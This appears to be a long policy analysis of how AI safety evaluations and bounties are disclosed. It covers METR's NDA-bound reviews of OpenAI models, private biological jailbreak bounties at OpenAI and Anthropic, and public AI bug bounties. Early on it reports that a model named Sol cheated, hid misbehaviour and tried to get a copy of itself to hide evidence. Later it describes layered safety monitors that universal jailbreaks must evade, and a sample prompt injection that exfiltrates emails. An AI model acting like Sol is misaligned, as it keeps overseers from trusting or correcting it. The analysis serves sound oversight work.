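METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. It didn't believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. To reach these conclusions, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores had shown a dangerous jump and were not yet public, the contract would have required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing a conclusion that relied on them.

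OpenAI doesn't use publication review to remove everything embarrassing. METR wrote in its report that Sol had cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and that OpenAI had told it about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. OpenAI also published bad news itself, including that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* calculates from OpenAI's figures that Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 of a sample of OpenAI employees' coding tasks.

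METR found the visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It added that it might worry more about a model that misbehaved much less, since such a model could have learned to avoid detection. Transformer pointed to a complicating result from Apollo Research, in which Sol remarked far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. This could mean that Sol recognised tests less often or had become better at not mentioning them. METR wrote that an ordinary pre-deployment evaluation can't settle the question, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

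### METR's note on independence

METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol opened with the same notice of OpenAI's review and approval as its GPT-5 evaluation. In a footnote to the Sol report, METR called it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental leaks. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was to check for confidential information and intellectual property, not to approve METR's conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review.

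According to the same footnote, METR could freely publish anything that depended only on information that was public by then, but OpenAI could legally have stopped it from sharing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. For this reason, METR wrote, readers should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

An informal understanding has some value, particularly between organisations that expect to work together again, and METR says both sides kept to this one. But it is likely to come under most strain when an assessor has a finding that could delay a launch or bring in a regulator, and the company's lawyers will then follow the contract rather than the understanding.

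METR has said for years that people overstate its role as an auditor. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (2024), it wrote that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had tested both under NDAs, with no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and no formal expectation that its findings would affect a release. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. OpenAI gave that team several early versions of GPT-4, but not the final version or any way to train the model further. METR called this work informal pilots or research collaborations.

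By 2026 METR was getting the final version and much more, but its right to publish had changed far less, at least for single-model evaluations like this one.

### What a veto does to readers

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new models, 30% have a serious flaw. Assessors test half of the models, and readers don't know which half. The test flags 80% of the flawed models it is used on and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. A company that can veto a report blocks every unfavorable one.

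Of the 500 models that assessors test, 150 have the flaw and 350 don't. The test flags 120 of the flawed models and 35 of the sound ones, which makes 155 bad reports. The other 345 reports are clean, but 30 of them are for models that have the flaw.

| What readers see | Models | Models with the flaw | Chance of a flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean report, with or without a veto | 345 | 30 | 9% |
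| Bad report, without a veto | 155 | 120 | 77% |
| No report, without a veto | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| No report, with a veto | 655 | 270 | 41% |

The 41% comes from mixing two groups. With a veto, the 155 models with blocked reports look just like the 500 that nobody tested:

(150 + 120) / (500 + 155) = 0.41

A clean report is as trustworthy with a veto as without one, because the company has no reason to block it. But a veto limits what readers can learn when no report appears. Suppose a hospital refuses to buy any model that is more likely than not to have the flaw. Without a veto, it would turn down the 155 models with bad reports. If the company blocks those reports, the hospital can infer only a 41% risk for each model, so it may buy any of them, including the 120 with the flaw. A hospital that doesn't know about the veto will do worse still, since it will assume the risk is only 30%.

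Readers could judge much better whether a model has a flaw if they knew which models assessors had tested. If OpenAI names an assessor and no report follows, the chance of a flaw under the assumptions of this example is 77%, the same as if the assessor had published the report. OpenAI would therefore gain little by vetoing it.

In practice, an assessor may publish nothing for innocent reasons, such as running out of time or finding nothing worth writing up. Assessors' confidentiality rules also make it harder to know who has tested what. METR discusses unreleased models internally under codenames such as "playful-panda". It also warns staff against confirming that they don't have access to something, because outsiders could then work out what they do have. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but they make the real situation more like the example, in which readers can't tell an untested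 model from one with a blocked report.

METR's pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI raised the same difficulty in a milder form. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that any company could leave the study silently before approving the use of its non-public information. A company that disliked its results could have left, and readers could not have told it from one that never took part. All four stayed, so no company's results were withheld this way.

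The example makes companies look worse than they may be, because a company that blocks a report may still fix the flaw. If companies repaired 90 of the 120 flaws behind the blocked reports, 180 of the 655 models without a report would have a flaw, or 27%. That is slightly better than if nobody had tested anything. Private testing can therefore make products safer even when the public learns nothing. But readers would have to trust that the repairs were made, and other developers with the same flaw wouldn't hear about it.

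A missing report would also be stronger evidence of a flaw if testing became more common. If assessors tested 90% of models and companies still blocked all the bad reports, the chance that a model without a report had a flaw would rise to 65%. Companies with good reports would then have a strong reason to publish them.

### Why edits are harder to judge

A veto doesn't affect the reliability of clean reports, but edits can reduce it. If a company could edit one in five bad reports to look clean, 376 reports would look clean, and 54 of the models they cover would have the flaw. That is 14%, compared with 9% without the edits. If the company could edit half of the bad reports this way, the figure would be 21%.

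These sums are easy only because the example sorts every report into "clean" or "bad". An edit can remove a dangerous recipe without affecting the argument, but it can also leave a conclusion intact and remove the one transcript that would have made readers take it seriously. To calculate the effect, a reader would need to know how often companies make each kind of edit and how much each one changes what people believe, and nobody outside the process has those figures.

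METR made such cuts to its GPT-5 evaluation. Lucas Sato, a member of METR's staff, wrote that it had removed details of the checklist of assurances OpenAI gave METR, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI on 1 August, six days before publication. He wrote that none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

There is no reason to doubt him, but the missing details could matter to a reader who wanted to check the conclusions independently. METR's later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, relied on OpenAI's assurances that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that the company knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results. METR assumed these statements were true and told readers it had not verified them. A reader who saw OpenAI's exact wording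 might notice a qualification that the summary leaves out.

Companies and assessors can make edits easier to judge by marking where they are, saying what kind of material is missing, and letting someone who has read the full text comment on the cuts. For example, METR read the full version of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR told readers that the public version accurately showed where Anthropic had made redactions, and that Anthropic's stated reasons justified them on balance. Readers still have to trust METR, but METR didn't write the report and had less to gain from the cuts than Anthropic did.

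METR was less strict in its own pilot study and noted redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting details supporting its main claims were redacted without a note.

### Holding back without being told to

A company may never need to use its veto if assessors soften their reports before sending them in. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes an implicit pressure on assessors to avoid findings or disclosures that could lose them access to future models.

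This can happen to an assessor that takes no money and cares only about public safety. Let *F* be the public value of a criticism, *V* the value of everything the assessor could reveal through future access, and *q* the extra chance of losing that access if it publishes. The assessor does more good by keeping quiet whenever

*q* × *V* > *F*

If future access is worth 20 times as much as one minor criticism, a 10% chance of losing it is enough to make silence the better choice. A warning of imminent disaster has a very large *F*, so the assessor should publish it even if that ends their access. The formula therefore predicts that the gravest warnings will still get out but small and medium-sized criticisms will disappear. Readers may not miss any one of those criticisms, but together they could change the public's view of a company.

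In the pilot study, METR wrote, "In some cases we refrained from making an unflattering claim", and explained that these claims were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies and set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. METR connects these choices to its need for strong working relationships with the companies, but stands by its conclusions.

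A careful researcher would leave out a weak and marginal claim about anybody, so the omission isn't evidence that METR hid something important. Readers probably lost more from the decision not to invite comparisons, because someone choosing between two companies' products, or a legislator deciding which practices to require, would want to know which company was doing better.

METR's confidentiality policy similarly limits what its staff say in conversation. They may tell people that a company's safety framework lacks a component METR recommends, as long as they rely on public information. Outside official communications, the policy asks them to avoid sweeping statements, such as that a particular company has nothing close to a given capability. This is meant to prevent leaks, since a sweeping statement from someone with inside access can reveal what they have seen. As a result, outsiders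 also hear fewer informal warnings from some of the people best placed to give them.

METR says OpenAI's review led to no problematic changes in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. This assurance covers only changes made after METR had written a draft, and nobody can check what an assessor decided to leave out before then.

There is also evidence that assessors will risk displeasing a company. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026), which had seen non-public material, published a review saying that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The criticism evidently didn't end the relationship, since METR worked with Anthropic to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 that September.

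### What assessors would lose without confidentiality

The best reply to these criticisms is that without NDAs, assessors would see much less. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with developers. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR could test those models without permission because anyone can download them, but it had no developer to tell it about internal incidents or how training might have taught a model to hide its reasoning.

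Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, such as details of its computing power and training. Anthropic therefore prefers to give outside evaluators deep access and have them share their evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals.

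Suppose that, in the earlier example, assessors without an NDA can publish everything but get such poor access that their test catches only 40% of flaws. A model with a clean report then still has a 22% chance of having the flaw, compared with 9% under the better test. But the public now sees 95 bad reports, 60 of them about models that really have the flaw. Under the veto, the public saw none of the better test's 155 bad reports.

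If the company will repair whatever the assessors find, the stronger test is more useful because it finds 120 flaws instead of 60. If the company can't be trusted to do that, the public is better off with the weaker test and the freedom to publish, because the hospital would avoid 60 flawed models with that test and none with the vetoed one.

However, a company can protect its confidential information without having a veto over the assessor's report. For its pilot study, METR received the four companies' most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, but none had the right to approve the public report. As a courtesy, METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date, and it made minor corrections in response to their comments.

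This gave the companies both protections that OpenAI says it wants from publication review. It was also only a pilot, which METR says it did not design to provide robust accountability. The companies could redact any information about themselves. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026 for a first phase of embedded evaluations.

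## OpenAI's private bounty for biological safeguards

Since July 2025, OpenAI has offered cash prizes to people who can get its models to answer forbidden questions about biology. OpenAI decides who may enter, and every entrant signs an NDA. External assessors can publish a report if OpenAI approves it, but the bounty's public terms include no such option. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people have entered, how many attempts they have made, or whether anyone has won.

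Anthropic has run similar bounties since 2024 and has published detailed results from several. Those results help readers judge what a bounty can prove, even when its own results are secret.

### The rules since July 2025

The first round covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) required applicants to submit their name, affiliation, track record and a 150-word plan. OpenAI also invited people from its list of trusted biology red-teamers. It kept nearly the same rules for the second round (*GPT‑5 bio bug bounty*, 2025) and changed several for the third (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme (OpenAI, 2026).

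| | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Ongoing programme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | ChatGPT agent only | GPT-5 only | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop only | GPT-5.6 at launch; product not stated |
| Questions | Ten, biological and chemical | Ten, biological and chemical | Five, biological | Number not stated |
| Top reward | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July 2026 | $50,000 |
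| Admission | Application or invitation | Application or invitation | Application or invitation | Rolling applications |
| Applications | 17 to 29 July 2025 | 25 August to 15 September 2025 | 23 April to 22 June 2026 | From 9 July 2026 |
| Testing | From 29 July 2025 | From 16 September 2025 | 28 April to 27 July 2026 | No end date |
| Confidentiality | "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA" | Same wording | Same wording | Entrants "will sign a NDA" |

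The testing dates for GPT-5.5 come from heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which makes it an unusual choice for testing biological safeguards, and OpenAI's application page gives no reason for the choice.

In the first two rounds, OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions using several prompts, but it dropped this prize in 2026. The new top reward of $50,000 is well below the $172,000 maximum for OpenAI's general security bounty (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

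Each time, OpenAI released the model before entrants began attacking it, so the bounty could lead to fixes but could not affect the decision to release.

It is also unclear which model entrants are attacking now. OpenAI still names GPT-5.6 on the programme's public page, although it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It said in July that it would communicate changes of scope "to our researchers", so it may have added the newer models without telling anyone else.

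### What an entrant has to do

To win the top prize, an entrant needs one prompt that gets the model to answer every question from a clean chat, meaning a new conversation with no earlier messages. Since the GPT-5 round, the prompt also has to work "without prompting moderation". The public rules don't define this phrase, but it presumably means that the automated monitors must not intervene.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes those monitors. A fast program first checks whether a conversation concerns biology or another sensitive subject. If it does, a second model compares the exchange with a list of threats and blocks the most dangerous answers. On the two larger GPT-5.6 models, another program monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while a further check runs. A winning prompt has to get past these monitors and the model's own training to refuse.

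This test is demanding, but OpenAI has a good reason to concentrate on universal jailbreaks. It expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help with many steps, so it worries less about a single bad answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument for Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*, saying that a novice can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one and needs reliable, detailed help with nearly all the steps.

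In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, the most successful entrant got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If a project has ten steps and an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a full answer to each, the probability of getting all ten is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. That figure overstates the protection, because an attacker can try again or look up a missing step elsewhere. An expert may also need help with only two or three steps, and OpenAI's list of threats includes experts.

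### What the contest leaves out

In either version of the bounty, a prompt must get dangerous answers to every question to win the main prize, so a safeguard could fail most of the time without anyone winning. If a prompt has an 80% chance of working on any given question, and the chances are independent, it has an 11% chance of working on all ten questions and a 33% chance of working on all five. The move from ten questions to five therefore probably made the prize easier to win, unless OpenAI also chose harder questions.

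OpenAI may pay smaller awards for partial wins "at our discretion", but it publishes no scale, so entrants can't count on them. Someone who expects to spend 100 hours on the contest and has a 10% chance of winning $25,000 can expect to earn $25 an hour, or $50 an hour with the new $50,000 prize. A specialist could reasonably decide to do something else. In the first three rounds, only the first universal jailbreak earned the top prize, so anyone who found a second one also had to rely on OpenAI's discretion. The July 2026 announcement doesn't repeat that limit.

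The rules also exclude failures that the monitors catch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), expert red-teamers outside the bounty could make the model itself fail on biology if they persisted. The monitor identified the jailbreaks that mattered most, and the final configuration blocked all those that OpenAI had verified. This is a reasonable way to build a safeguard, but it depends heavily on the monitor. OpenAI gave no figures for how many red-teamers took part, how often the model failed, or how long they needed to make it fail.

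The contest also doesn't test whether a model's safeguards fail over a long conversation, because every attempt starts from a clean chat. This is a significant gap, since OpenAI expects attackers to rely mainly on persistent probing. The company has other defences against that, including reviews of accounts that keep asking suspicious questions, but a contest that rewards a single prompt can't measure them. Results from Codex Desktop also may not hold for ChatGPT or the interface that software developers use. The challenge covered chemical weapons in 2025 but no longer did by April 2026.

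Outsiders also can't judge whether the questions represent real danger, because OpenAI keeps them secret. The choice of questions can determine the result. In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, more than 30 reports contained a useful answer to the easiest question, but only four to the hardest. A mediocre safeguard would look excellent if all five questions were as hard as that one, and someone could win with a prompt of little use to a terrorist if they were all easy.

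### A strong safeguard or a weak search

Suppose that nobody has ever won OpenAI's bounty. This could mean that the safeguards are very good, or that a handful of people tried for an afternoon. Let *T* be the average number of hours of skilled work needed to find a universal jailbreak, and *H* the number of hours that entrants actually spent. If discoveries come at random, the chance that nobody finds one is

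*P* = *e*<sup>−*H*/*T*</sup>

This chance is about 5% when *H* is three times *T*. So if entrants work for 60 hours and find nothing, readers can be fairly confident only that a jailbreak takes more than 20 hours to find on average. If entrants find nothing in 4,720 hours, the central estimate for Anthropic's 2024 bounty, the figure rises to almost 1,600 hours. A determined attacker could easily spend 20 hours looking for a jailbreak, but far fewer attackers would spend 1,600.

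For OpenAI's bounty, readers don't know *H* or whether anyone has won. Someone may have won in 2025 and helped OpenAI repair a serious flaw, which would make the programme a success. The doubled reward doesn't show whether anyone did. OpenAI might have raised it because nobody was winning, because too few people were trying, or because Anthropic was paying more.

OpenAI publishes much more about some of its other tests. It reports in the GPT-5.6 system card that four private red-teaming organisations attacked the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026, and that it used over 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The card's section on safeguards gives no figures from the bounty, although the GPT-5.5 round had been running for ten weeks by then.

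### Anthropic's bounties and public challenge

Anthropic's bounties test its Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that read users' questions and the main model's answers and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples based on a written list of what is and isn't allowed. In 2024 Anthropic gave entrants access to an unreleased version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It ran the contest with HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties.

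About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 of them. Sharma and colleagues counted 183, fewer than half of those invited, as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The researchers used usage logs and a survey to estimate that entrants worked a total of 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour.

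None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, even by the looser of two standards, which required half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But nine reports passed that standard on more than six questions. A company that announced only the number of full wins would have reported zero and left out these nine. Sharma and colleagues thought, however, that many of the better-scoring answers were less useful than they looked, because entrants had learned to exploit the scoring system.

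Anthropic also disclosed that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. This makes the result much less impressive, because a safeguard that refuses so many requests is hard to jailbreak but too restrictive for any company to sell in a product.

Anthropic then built a version that refused far fewer harmless requests, and in February 2025 it invited the public to attack that version in a challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and held more than 300,000 chats with the model. The number who passed the first question was also 339, so the total may leave out people who didn't pass it.

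Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. If Anthropic had ended the challenge after five days, it could truthfully have announced that hundreds of people had tried and failed. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case. It paid the four $55,000 in total, including prizes for two who hadn't qualified under the original rules, and published their names.

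Anthropic ran another bounty in 2025 on classifiers it had not yet deployed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reports results for four generations of the system. For each generation, entrants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Safeguard | Attempts | Attacks that answered at least six questions | Universal jailbreaks |
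| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older system, with separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
| Version built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The entrants who found the four universal jailbreaks in the older system reported needing 27 hours on average. The one in the second system took 100 hours. The bounty produced no universal jailbreak for the third system, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. In that case, at least, the lack of a winner did not mean the system had no universal jailbreaks, and readers know this only because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

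Published counts also let readers check a company's conclusions. Cunningham and colleagues report that the newest version had the lowest rate of serious failures, with one failure in 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. So the new version is probably stronger, especially since its testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, but the bounty alone doesn't prove it. The new version refused only 0.05% of real traffic in a trial, so its low failure rate doesn't come from blocking everything.

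Anthropic has an interest in these papers because they promote a safeguard it invented. It could have kept quiet about a bounty that went badly. Still, it published successful attacks on its own systems in enough detail for readers to find weaknesses in its case.

### What Anthropic runs now

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is a permanent scheme on HackerOne that pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Like OpenAI's, it focuses on biology, requires an application and gives participants a secret set of questions. Participants get free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest, most advanced model with its current classifiers, so they know roughly which system they are attacking. Anthropic pays for partial success on a sliding scale but reserves the final decision.

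Anthropic's NDA is about as strict as OpenAI's. Entrants may say that the programme exists and that they are in it. Without permission, they may not disclose any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed, or information about the questions, models, classifiers or other entrants. But Anthropic may keep, share and publish their submissions indefinitely.

The two companies therefore differ mainly in what they have chosen to publish. Anthropic's current terms do not commit it to releasing results, so it could choose differently next time.

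### What could safely be public

An NDA with no end date makes sense for the attacks, the questions and the model's answers, because they could help an attacker even after a jailbreak is fixed. A small variation on the jailbreak may still work, and the same prompt might work on another company's model. A list of questions could also show an attacker which steps experts consider most important.

These reasons all apply less strongly to a count. If a company reported, to use invented figures, that 40 people had spent 900 hours and found one universal jailbreak, which it had repaired, readers would learn a lot about the safeguard and attackers would learn no method.

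A report of a win would still confirm to an attacker that a universal jailbreak had existed, and the hours would suggest how much work it might take to find another. But OpenAI already says in the GPT-5.6 system card that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. It has also published similar results about its cyber safeguards without describing the attacks. AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and it found more in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. Biology may call for more caution, so a company could repair the flaw before publishing the number.

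Outside assessors have also published results on biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates when the group received access to the model and delivered its findings to OpenAI. An early version of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening when OpenAI's separate biological monitors were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with all the safeguards switched on had refused throughout. SecureBio published these results without explaining how to get dangerous help from the model.

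Publishing counts of universal jailbreaks has drawbacks for companies too. Journalists might compare two bounties with quite different questions, and a company that reports four universal jailbreaks can look worse than one that reports nothing. This could tempt a company to invite weaker testers or end a round early. Publishing the hours worked and the number of active entrants would make both easier to spot. Publishing the best partial score and the share of harmless requests that the safeguard refuses would help readers judge a count of zero.

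Readers would still have to trust OpenAI's counts and its choice of questions. OpenAI doesn't publish its most sensitive scenarios for biological attacks, but it has shown them to a few trusted outside groups, whose input helped it develop new tests. To address the trust problem, it could ask one of those groups to examine the bounty's questions and records and state publicly whether the questions are realistic and the counts correct.

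## What public bug bounties pay for and what they exclude

Public bug bounties are open to many more people than OpenAI's biology contest, and the companies publish the rules. They pay mainly for flaws in software, such as a bug that lets one customer read another's chats. Someone who finds that a model gives dangerous or biased answers can usually only send the company unpaid feedback.

### Payment and silence

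Security researchers were arguing about bug bounties before there were any for chatbots. In 2020 the trade magazine CSO published an investigation by J.M. Porup in which critics accused platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd of helping companies buy researchers' silence. One was Katie Moussouris, HackerOne's former chief policy officer. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher can eventually publish a flaw if the vendor is slow to fix it, but in a private bounty the researcher may have to accept an NDA to get paid. The vendor can then leave the flaw unfixed without anyone warning its users.

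In 2019, Jonathan Leitschuh turned down a reward for discovering that a web page could switch on the camera of a Mac with Zoom installed. The terms would have stopped him from publishing the flaw even after Zoom fixed it. He waited 90 days and published, and Zoom then changed the design, which it had at first defended.

*Bounty Everything*, a 2022 Data & Society study by Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens based on interviews with hackers, criticises bounty work as a form of piecework. A company pays for each bug it accepts, but not for time spent on work that doesn't produce one. People who live on these payments have a financial reason to avoid disputes with the company that decides them.

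The platforms respond that finders agree to the terms in advance, and that a company new to bounties may need a private trial before it can handle reports from everyone. HackerOne's guidelines at the time also let a finder publish after 180 days if a company would not set a date. These arguments are a good defence of private programmes for companies that would otherwise accept no reports, but a weaker one for a large company that has handled reports for years.

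### From report to reward

Anthropic runs its public security bounty on HackerOne, and its rules leave many decisions to be made after a report arrives. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run a command without asking the user's permission. Under the rules published on 7 May 2026, she can take part unless she is under US sanctions or lives in a sanctioned country. She must use a HackerOne email address and label her test traffic with her username. Her report must include steps that reproduce the flaw and a working demonstration.

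Reviewers then triage the report, checking whether the flaw is real, in scope and not already reported. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. It pays only for the first report it can reproduce, and pays one bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause.

In May, Anthropic was already working on a broad fix for ways to bypass Claude Code's permission prompt. It warned that it would probably close further reports of such bypasses as duplicates, so a researcher might earn nothing even if her method was new. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* similarly excludes types of flaw that the company is already trying to fix broadly. These exclusions save companies from paying repeatedly for variants of one weakness. But researchers can't see a company's list of known problems, so they have to trust the company when it says a flaw is already covered.

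Duplicate reports also make researchers' pay uncertain. If four people find the same flaw and each is equally likely to report it first, a $10,000 reward is worth an average of $2,500 to each of them. That average falls as AI tools lead more people to the same flaws.

The company then rates the severity of the flaw, which largely determines the reward. Under a July 2024 version of its security bounty rules, OpenAI initially rated most reports on a standard scale that Bugcrowd maintains. It could change the rating and the reward "at OpenAI's sole discretion", but promised a detailed explanation for any downgrade. Microsoft also grades how well the finder wrote the report. For a critical flaw that lets an attacker inject code into Copilot, it pays $30,000 if the report is high-quality and $10,000 if it is poor.

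The company also decides whether the finder may publish. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to disclose flaws, but it forbids them to reveal even that a flaw exists without its written permission. It sets no deadline for giving permission and makes no exception for duplicate reports, so the Claude Code researcher could end up unpaid and unable to publish. OpenAI's 2024 rules also required the company's permission, but set a goal of giving it within 90 days. Though not a promise, this gave researchers a date to hold the company to.

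Anthropic's terms are still milder than the assessor contracts that OpenAI has published. Anthropic presents the restriction as a matter of timing and claims no right to approve what researchers write. It also promises never to stop them from reporting a similar flaw to another company, an allowance that doesn't appear in the published excerpts from OpenAI's contracts. These terms now cover more people, because Anthropic closed its separate programme for reporting vulnerabilities in 2026 and moved it into the bounty (Anthropic, 2026).

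### What has changed since 2023

When OpenAI launched its security bounty in April 2023, it excluded reports about the content of prompts and answers unless they also showed a verifiable effect on security. According to TechTarget, OpenAI explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs". Google (2023) set much the same limit later that year. It would pay for reports of a hidden instruction that changed a victim's account, but not for a jailbreak or a false answer in the finder's own session.

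The companies have since widened their programmes, mostly to cover AI agents. OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 for problems that may not count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks that hijack a user's agent, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information about how its models reason, and ways to evade account bans. In 2025 Google moved its rewards for AI flaws into a separate programme. By then it had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google's Chrome bounty now also covers flaws in the browser's AI features (Google, *VRP 2025 Year in Review*).

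Microsoft began paying for moderate flaws in Copilot in February 2025, but that September it removed "Model Manipulation" from its table of rewards to match its severity classification.

All of these public programmes still exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI allows one possible exception, decided case by case, for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

### Three findings

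Three invented findings show what these rules mean in practice.

- **Data leak:** An agent reads a web page that contains hidden instructions, and sends the user's private emails to the attacker who wrote them.
- **Forbidden answer:** A prompt gets a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb.
- **Biased advice:** A chatbot tells women to ask for lower salaries than men with the same qualifications.

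| Programme | Data leak | Forbidden answer | Biased advice | May the finder publish? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Paid, up to $7,500, if the attack works at least half the time | Refused, with rare exceptions | Probably refused; no category fits | With OpenAI's permission, if the 2024 security rules still apply |
| Google's AI programme | Paid, up to $15,000 before bonuses | Redirected to product feedback | Redirected to product feedback | After reasonable notice to Google |
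| Microsoft Copilot | Paid, up to $12,000 as information disclosure | Redirected, normally unpaid | Redirected, normally unpaid | After coordinating with Microsoft |
| Anthropic's security bounty | Depends on the cause | Redirected to an email address | Redirected to an email address | With written confirmation, for security flaws |
| Anthropic's invited safety bounty | Refused | Refused, because it isn't about biology | Refused | Only with permission, even after a repair |

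#### The data leak

The data leak fits best because it has a victim and the company can test a fix. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the top reward in March as $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible problem reported with clear suggestions for fixing it. OpenAI may transfer a report between its safety and security bounties. A transfer could greatly change the finder's reward, because critical flaws in OpenAI's main products can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000 under the security bounty, according to Pogorelec.

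OpenAI's requirement that an attack work at least half the time excludes some serious flaws. If an attack works one time in five and 1,000 people's agents read the page containing it, about 200 of those people lose private data. OpenAI has some reason for a threshold, because its staff can't easily confirm a fix if the attack usually fails anyway. But whether an attack qualifies also depends on luck. OpenAI's announcement doesn't set a number of trials, and in ten trials, an attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% has only a 62% chance of succeeding at least five times.

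Reports on Google's rules seem to conflict over prompt injection. SecurityWeek lists prompt injections among the exclusions, but Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* says Google pays for flaws such as a prompt injection that sends out summaries of a victim's emails. Both can be right if Google pays for the data theft but not for the injection alone. Particle News puts the maximum reward for data-theft flaws at $15,000, plus bonuses for quality and novelty.

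At Microsoft, the reward also depends on the version of Copilot. A critical information disclosure flaw in the consumer version can earn $12,000. Microsoft offered at most $8,000 for such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which people use at work with their company's email and documents. Only participants in a hacking event were eligible, and the programme ran from 17 February to 18 March 2026. Others can still report the flaw and may receive an award under Microsoft's general policy, but that reward is less certain, even though Microsoft 365 Copilot often holds more sensitive data than the consumer version.

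Anthropic could classify the data leak as covered by its security bounty or excluded from it. If the agent bypassed a permission check, the cause is a flaw in its code, which the bounty covers. If the model simply obeyed the hidden text, Anthropic could call that a problem with the model's responses, which the bounty excludes.

#### The forbidden answer

None of these programmes clearly entitles a finder to payment for getting a model to produce bomb instructions. Microsoft asks finders to report such answers under the label "AI derived harm", Google asks them to use the feedback tools in its products, and Anthropic provides an email address. OpenAI could make an exception for a problem with a discrete fix, but jailbreaks rarely have one.

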